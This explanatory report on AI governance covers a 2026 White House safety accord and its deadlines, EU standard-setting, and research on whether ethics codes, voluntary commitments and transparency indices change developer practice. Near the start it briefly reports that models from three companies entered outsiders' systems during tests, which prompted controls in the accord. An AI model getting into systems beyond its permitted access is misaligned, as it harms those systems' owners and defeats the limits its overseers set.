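On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on AI safety. It had no dates at first. A White House task force, which Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports adopted its charter in October, met the companies on 3 December and agreed on some. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, gives the terms:

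| Deadline | What each company agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, including on whether models get into systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

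The second item matches a failure from earlier in the year, when models from three of the six companies entered outsiders' systems during tests.

A company that misses a deadline faces no automatic consequence. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding", and Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that it carries no penalties. A company that aimed to hold the board meeting on time but missed the date would still have met its commitment.

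Other laws could apply indirectly. A company that falsely announced it had hired an auditor might face a deception case, or a claim from investors if its shares were publicly traded. A company that wrote the accord's controls into its published framework could have to follow them under SB 53. The government could also stop buying from a company, as it showed it was willing to do in its February dispute with Anthropic. But that dispute was about Anthropic's refusal to loosen its restrictions, so it is poor evidence that the government would punish a company for being slow to hire a safety auditor.

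The more immediate weakness is the criteria the auditors will use. Auditors ordinarily check a company against existing criteria, such as ISO/IEC 42001. Here they are due to start a month before the minimum standards are due, and the White House's wording suggests that each company will have its own standards. An auditor could report that a company met its internal standards without being able to tell the public whether those standards were any good. It would help if the companies published both the standards and the auditors' findings. Even so, firm dates make it easy to tell if a company has done nothing, which was not true of the accord in September.

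### Should private bodies write rules with legal force?

The European route gives private organisations the most influence over law, and has attracted the most criticism. CEN and CENELEC are private associations, but when the Commission cites one of their standards, that standard helps determine whether a company has broken the law, even though no parliament voted on it.

Supporters defend this mainly by pointing to expertise. Members of the European Parliament can agree that data should be representative, but few could write a test for it, and most people with the skills to do so work for companies. The Commission adds that companies can reasonably take an active part because they will be the main users of the standards. The Commission also reviews the finished text, so the private bodies don't make the final decision.

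Producing AI standards has so far been no faster than legislating, although speed is another traditional argument for standards, since a committee can update one without reopening the law. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Official Journal published it 39 months later, in July 2024. Drafting a single standard on quality management and getting it cited took 41 months from the request for standards in May 2023. Updates may go faster once a full set exists.

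Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and release minutes and working documents. The Commission answered with a survey of JTC 21, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of participants.

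That figure doesn't settle much. If 52 of every 100 experts came from these four groups, 30 could be academics, 15 officials, five independents and only two from charities. An "independent" may also have clients, which is why the campaigners asked about consultants. A head count also doesn't measure influence, because an engineer paid to work on a draft three days a week will shape more of it than a volunteer who reads it in their spare time.

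The public does have some representation. The EU gives money to four organisations that speak for consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses in standards work:

| Organisation | Interest | Average EU grant per year |
|---|---|---|
| SBS | Small businesses | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environment | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 |

The money has to cover all kinds of products, from toys to lifts, as well as AI. All four follow the AI committee, though ECOS takes little part in the technical discussions. SBS chairs the working group that produced EN 18286, and ANEC contributed to the standard from the start. They can argue for changes to the text, but the national standards bodies vote on it. The Commission acknowledges that such groups still struggle with the cost and length of the process.

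Secrecy about who the experts work for is harder to justify than industry's role. On the committee's internal platform, even Commission officials can see only which national body appointed an expert, not who employs them. Under the code of conduct, participants must not reveal one another's identity or affiliation when they use information from meetings outside the official minutes. An expert's employer need not be hidden, even though such rules may help people speak freely and CEN and CENELEC have a commercial interest in drafts that they will later sell. A reader who knew that three of the people drafting a rule on bias worked for makers of hiring software could still judge the rule on its merits, and would know which provisions to check first.

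The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness and made several suggestions. Her suggestions don't bind CEN or CENELEC, which were not the subject of the inquiry.

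The Commission accepts that the Court of Justice's 2024 ruling on access to harmonised standards applies to an AI standard once it is cited in the Official Journal. On that reasoning, anyone has been able to request EN 18286 from the Commission since October without paying a national standards body. Requesting a standard is still slower than opening a law online, and the ruling doesn't cover drafts. A small firm or charity that wants to influence the standard on bias has to read and comment on the draft during the public enquiry, before it has a right to see the final text.

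## Evidence on whether guidelines change what developers do

Free access to EN 18286 does little good if companies adopt the standard without changing what they do. Assessing a guideline's effect involves four separate questions: whether organisations adopt it, whether their teams follow it, whether companies keep their public promises, and whether fewer people are harmed. For example, the maker of the CV-scoring tool could adopt the AI RMF without its engineers ever comparing selection rates. If they did compare them, the company could still break a promise to publish the result. Even if it published the result, the same applicants could still be turned down.

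### What companies say they have adopted

Most figures on adoption come from asking managers. Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey surveyed business leaders for the *AI Index* two years running, with these results:

| Share of organisations that say they | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Have no responsible-AI policy | 24% | 11% |
| Actively work to reduce inaccuracy | 55% | 71% |
| Actively work on equity and fairness | 29% | 22% |
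| Had an AI incident | 8% | 8% |

In McKinsey's survey, 36 per cent of respondents said ISO/IEC 42001 influenced their decisions on responsible AI, and 33 per cent named the AI RMF. McKinsey didn't offer either answer in 2024, so the results don't show whether their influence is growing. More respondents named laws, with 60 per cent naming the EU's data protection regulation and 43 per cent naming its AI Act.

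Policies became more common while work on fairness declined, which is a good reason not to treat a policy as evidence of a practice. Some of the change may come from differences in who answered the surveys. The earlier survey covered more than 750 leaders in 38 countries, according to McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*, and the later one covered about 500 organisations, according to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026). Neither year's results include China.

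The respondents were also responsible for, or expert in, AI governance, risk or investment, and a company that employs such a person is more likely to have a policy. If 400 of 1,000 companies had someone in charge of AI governance, and 90 per cent of those had a policy, against 20 per cent of the other 600, a survey that reached only the 400 would find 90 per cent adoption. The true figure would be 48 per cent (360 + 120 companies out of 1,000). People in charge of AI governance also have a reason to say that their company's policy exists and works.

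McKinsey scores organisations from 1 to 4 on how far their managers say they have put responsible AI into practice, and the average was 2.3. At level 2 an organisation is still integrating the practices, and at level 3 it has all the necessary ones in place, so most organisations haven't finished. Although this is self-reported, it is more believable because it is unflattering. McKinsey also found that companies spending $25 million or more on responsible AI scored higher and profited more from AI. That is weak evidence that the spending raises profits, because only large companies can spend that much and McKinsey sells advice on how to spend it.

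### Does reading a code change a decision?

An experiment can give more direct evidence of behaviour than a survey of managers. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports an experiment on the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. About half of each group learned only that the company had strong ethical standards. The others learned that its culture was based on the ACM code, read a short version of the code and got a link to the full text.

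Everyone then decided what to do in 11 situations, most of them based on questions that programmers had posted online. One resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software to cheat emissions tests. There was no statistically significant difference between those who saw the code of ethics and those who didn't in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals. In the Volkswagen case, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code were willing to write the software (43 per cent), as were 21 of the 56 who hadn't (38 per cent).

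The experiment was too small to show that codes don't work, although it is often cited as proof of that. In the Volkswagen case, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 13 percentage points fewer willing developers to 24 points more. If the code had reduced the share by 15 points, an experiment of this size would have missed the effect more often than not. The result can rule out a very large effect in that case, but not a smaller one that would still be useful.

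The study was also less likely to detect an effect of the code because the control group had been told about strong ethical standards too. Participants read the code once, on their own, and reported what they would do, not what they had done. The ACM code is mostly a set of principles for all computing. An instruction to compare error rates between groups might affect decisions more than an instruction to avoid harm, but McNamara and colleagues didn't test such an instruction. In other professions, several experiments found that people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, while others found no effect.

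One result suggests that real cases may work better than codes. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal after answering, and none of them was willing to write the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the story changed their minds. It would be easy to test this by giving half the participants a real case to read and the other half a code.

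### Why teams skip recommended practices

The developers in the experiment had no deadline and no manager. Interviews with people who work on AI products suggest that deadlines and managers affect what developers do more than having read the guidance does.

Some advice is too general to apply. Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, interviewed 35 practitioners and surveyed another 267. Researchers had concentrated on correcting models, while the practitioners more often wanted help collecting better data. They also wanted methods and examples for their own kind of product. The designers who used Google's guidebook also complained that its advice was too general.

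Giving developers time and authority is harder than giving them examples. For *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Madaio, Stark and colleagues worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies and found that fairness work often depended on a few committed individuals rather than on any regular process. If the one engineer who insists on checking selection rates changes jobs, the checks may stop.

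Incentives can also work against the advice. *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) drew on interviews with 26 practitioners, who described unclear accountability, rewards that didn't match the company's stated aims, and managers who acted only under outside pressure. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) reported similar problems among technology workers whose job was to get ethics into products. Their companies organised work around launches and rewarded measurable results. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships these workers relied on, and raising a problem could put their careers at risk.

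Managers give a different account. In the 2025 survey, 59 per cent named gaps in knowledge and training as a main obstacle, 48 per cent named a lack of money or staff, and only 14 per cent named a lack of support from executives. Both groups may be sincere. A manager who sees a team skip a test may conclude that the team needs training, while the team knows that the launch date left no time for the test. The difference affects the remedy, because training won't help an engineer who already knows what to do but has no power to delay a release.

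Interview studies can identify obstacles but are a poor way to estimate how common they are. People who agree to an hour-long interview about fairness probably care about it more than their colleagues do, and most of these interviews predate the spread of chatbots. Still, four research teams using different samples found overlapping obstacles, so these were unlikely to be specific to one company.

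### Promises to the White House

Public promises are easier for outsiders to check than a team's daily work. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments include testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and reporting on their limitations.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For each company and indicator, two researchers looked for evidence in documents the company had published by the end of 2024. They gave 1 point if they found enough evidence and 0 if they didn't. They initially agreed on about 76 per cent of the 480 scores and settled the rest by discussion.

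The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI did best, with 83 per cent, and Apple worst, with 13. The differences between indicators are more revealing than the ranking:

| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing safety information | 16 |
| Report safety evaluations | 5 |
| Red-team all the listed areas of risk | 2 |
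| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

All 16 companies told the public what their models could do, which they would have done anyway to sell them. All 16 also earned the point for joining a forum, which took little effort, through a consortium run by NIST. They did much worse on promises that cost money or might produce unfavorable results.

A company that scored zero on a commitment may still have kept it. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything, and a company may have had good security reasons for not disclosing how it guards its models. A point is also weak evidence that a company kept its word. The highest average, 92 per cent, was for marking AI-generated audio and images, but half the companies made no such models and got the points automatically. The other eight averaged 84 per cent. Meta earned the point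 for protecting children by working with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

With only 16 companies, one score can also change an average a lot. The paper gives a low average for protecting models from theft in both its summary (17 per cent) and its results (23 per cent). The discrepancy appears to come from Palantir, which has full marks in the table of scores but is listed in the text among the companies that scored zero.

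The most important gap is the lack of a baseline for what companies did before signing. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69 per cent and the next eight averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' practices were already closer to the promises. If OpenAI was red-teaming its models before July 2023, its point for red-teaming shows that it kept the promise, but not that the promise changed what it did. The researchers recommend that companies report after six months on what they did for each commitment, and that governments word commitments precisely enough for outsiders to check.

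Many newer promises are no easier to check. Twelve companies published frontier safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them against risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that combined the best practice from every framework would score 54 per cent, three times the median company's score. The paper also found much of the wording too vague for readers to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its commitments.

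Some companies changed commitments that were clearly worded. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that expert reviewers found OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development.

### What transparency scores measure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored developers since 2023, and the latest edition came out in December 2025. Its 100 indicators, each worth one point, cover how a company built its model, what the model can do and how people use it. Two members of the research team scored each indicator separately and agreed on 89 per cent of them. Agreement was higher than in the study of White House promises, probably because the indicators were more specific.

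Companies could then challenge the results. They corrected or added to an average of 19 answers each, which raised their scores by nearly ten points. Part of a company's score therefore reflects how much effort it put into responding to the researchers. Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to take part, and seven submitted a report, down from 14 the year before. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said its team was too busy.

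IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The three highest-scoring companies sell mainly to other businesses, which may ask more questions before they buy. Companies that had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models scored slightly higher than those that hadn't. Signing may have made companies more open, or companies that were already open may have been more willing to sign.

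The researchers rewrote most of the index for 2025, adding 55 indicators and changing 36, so individual cases are better evidence of growing secrecy than the fall in the average score. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its total score was among the highest.

Disclosure also isn't the same as good conduct. A company that publishes its electricity use gets the energy point however much it used, while a company that used very little but didn't publish the figure gets no point. A developer that trains its model on someone else's computers can earn the point by saying that it doesn't have the figure and naming the company that does. These rules are sensible for an index of transparency but would be odd for an index of responsibility, which is how people tend to read it.

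Disclosure still has some effect on conduct, because a company that must publish its error rates has a reason to lower them. It also lets other people find problems. But a buyer who wants to know whether a hiring tool is fair should look at the error rates themselves, rather than at whether the company earned a point for publishing them.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also tries to judge conduct. Independent experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Anthropic received the best overall grade in the July edition, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. The highest grade any company received was a B+ in information sharing and a D+ in existential safety (preparing for AI that could threaten humanity).

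These grades depend more on opinion than the transparency scores do. The institute campaigns on the largest risks from AI, and it chose which areas to grade. A reader who cares mostly about unfair hiring might weight those areas differently. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also cautions that the scores don't certify how safe a particular model is in use.

### Do guidelines reduce harm?

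None of these studies measured whether a guideline changed the number of people harmed. The survey comes closest, because it asked managers what their policies had achieved. In 2025, 25 per cent said that incidents had decreased, up from 17 per cent the year before. But only 8 per cent of organisations reported an incident in either year, which is too few to account for those answers. Many of the managers who reported a decrease must have been counting smaller problems, thinking of an earlier period or guessing.

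Among organisations that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30 to 50 per cent. That isn't good evidence of a decline in safety either, because only about 40 organisations (8 per cent of 500) had incidents.

Public incident counts also can't show on their own whether AI has become safer. The AI Incident Database, which collects cases where AI caused or nearly caused harm, listed 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025. Many more people used AI in 2025, and more journalists were looking for failures, so the count could rise even if each use became safer. If use had doubled, for example, the 55 per cent rise in incidents would mean a 22 per cent fall in the rate per use, but no one publishes a reliable total for use. To credit the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or Microsoft's Standard with any improvement, researchers would also need to know which companies followed it and what happened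 at similar companies that didn't.

Environmental researchers have made comparisons of this kind, with mixed results. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) studied Responsible Care, a voluntary programme in the US chemical industry that had no outside checks at the time. Its members cut their pollution no faster than other companies, and perhaps more slowly. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) found that US plants certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management-system standard, reduced emissions more than uncertified plants. This is mildly encouraging for outside audits and for ISO/IEC 42001, which is the same kind of standard for AI.

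It is only mildly encouraging because a factory's emissions are easier to define than an AI system's mistakes, and plant managers usually know what their plants emit. The researchers could make the comparison because US law already required plants to report their toxic emissions, whether or not they had joined a programme. There is no equivalent data for AI. The incident reports that California and the EU are starting to require might eventually provide it, but only for the companies and harms those laws cover.

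### Are guidelines mainly for show?

Critics call guidelines "ethics-washing" when they improve a company's image or hold off regulation without changing its products. *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (Wagner, 2018) made this criticism. In 2019 Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who had served on the European Commission's expert group on AI, wrote that the group's ethics guidelines were an example of ethics-washing. He had helped to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as autonomous weapons and scoring citizens on their behaviour. Other members, many of them from industry, had the red lines removed.

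The claim that guidelines make companies look better than they are has good support. Sixteen companies made commitments to the White House that included reporting on safety. Five of them published safety evaluations, but all 16 could tell customers that they had made the commitments. Vague frameworks and withdrawn promises also support the claim.

The claim that companies write guidelines to prevent regulation is harder to establish, because it concerns their motives and what lawmakers would otherwise have done. The White House commitments were supposed to last until regulation on the same subjects took effect, which is consistent with either a stopgap or a delaying tactic. Scores based on public documents can't show which it was, but companies' internal papers or lobbying records might.

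Defenders of guidelines reply that even an imperfect one gives employees something to cite when they object. Users of Google's guidebook described using it to win arguments, and practitioners who worked with Madaio and colleagues thought a fairness checklist could strengthen individual advocates. The ACM experiment isn't evidence against this, since its participants had nobody to argue with. But these reports are people's impressions, and the ethics workers who feared for their careers presumably had a company policy to cite too. A guideline probably helps employees most when it also names someone who can stop a release.

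A second defence of guidelines is that auditors can check companies against them. That works when a document sets specific requirements, such as a record that a team must keep or a gap between groups that it must not exceed, but not for most of the frontier frameworks if Stelling and colleagues are right that readers often can't tell whether a company has complied.

The best-supported defence of guidelines is that lawmakers draw on them. The preamble to the EU AI Act refers to the seven principles in the guidelines that Metzinger criticised, and the Act bans some of the social scoring that he wanted prohibited. Texas wrote NIST's Generative AI Profile into its law, and California made companies' own safety frameworks enforceable. Voluntary guidelines did not prevent legislation in these places, if companies hoped they would.

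Company frameworks may have subtly influenced regulation. A legislature that starts from a company's framework is likely to keep its definitions and omissions, and California lets each developer write the rules it must then follow. A framework that does little to constrain the company that wrote it can later become the basis of a law, with its vague passages unchanged.
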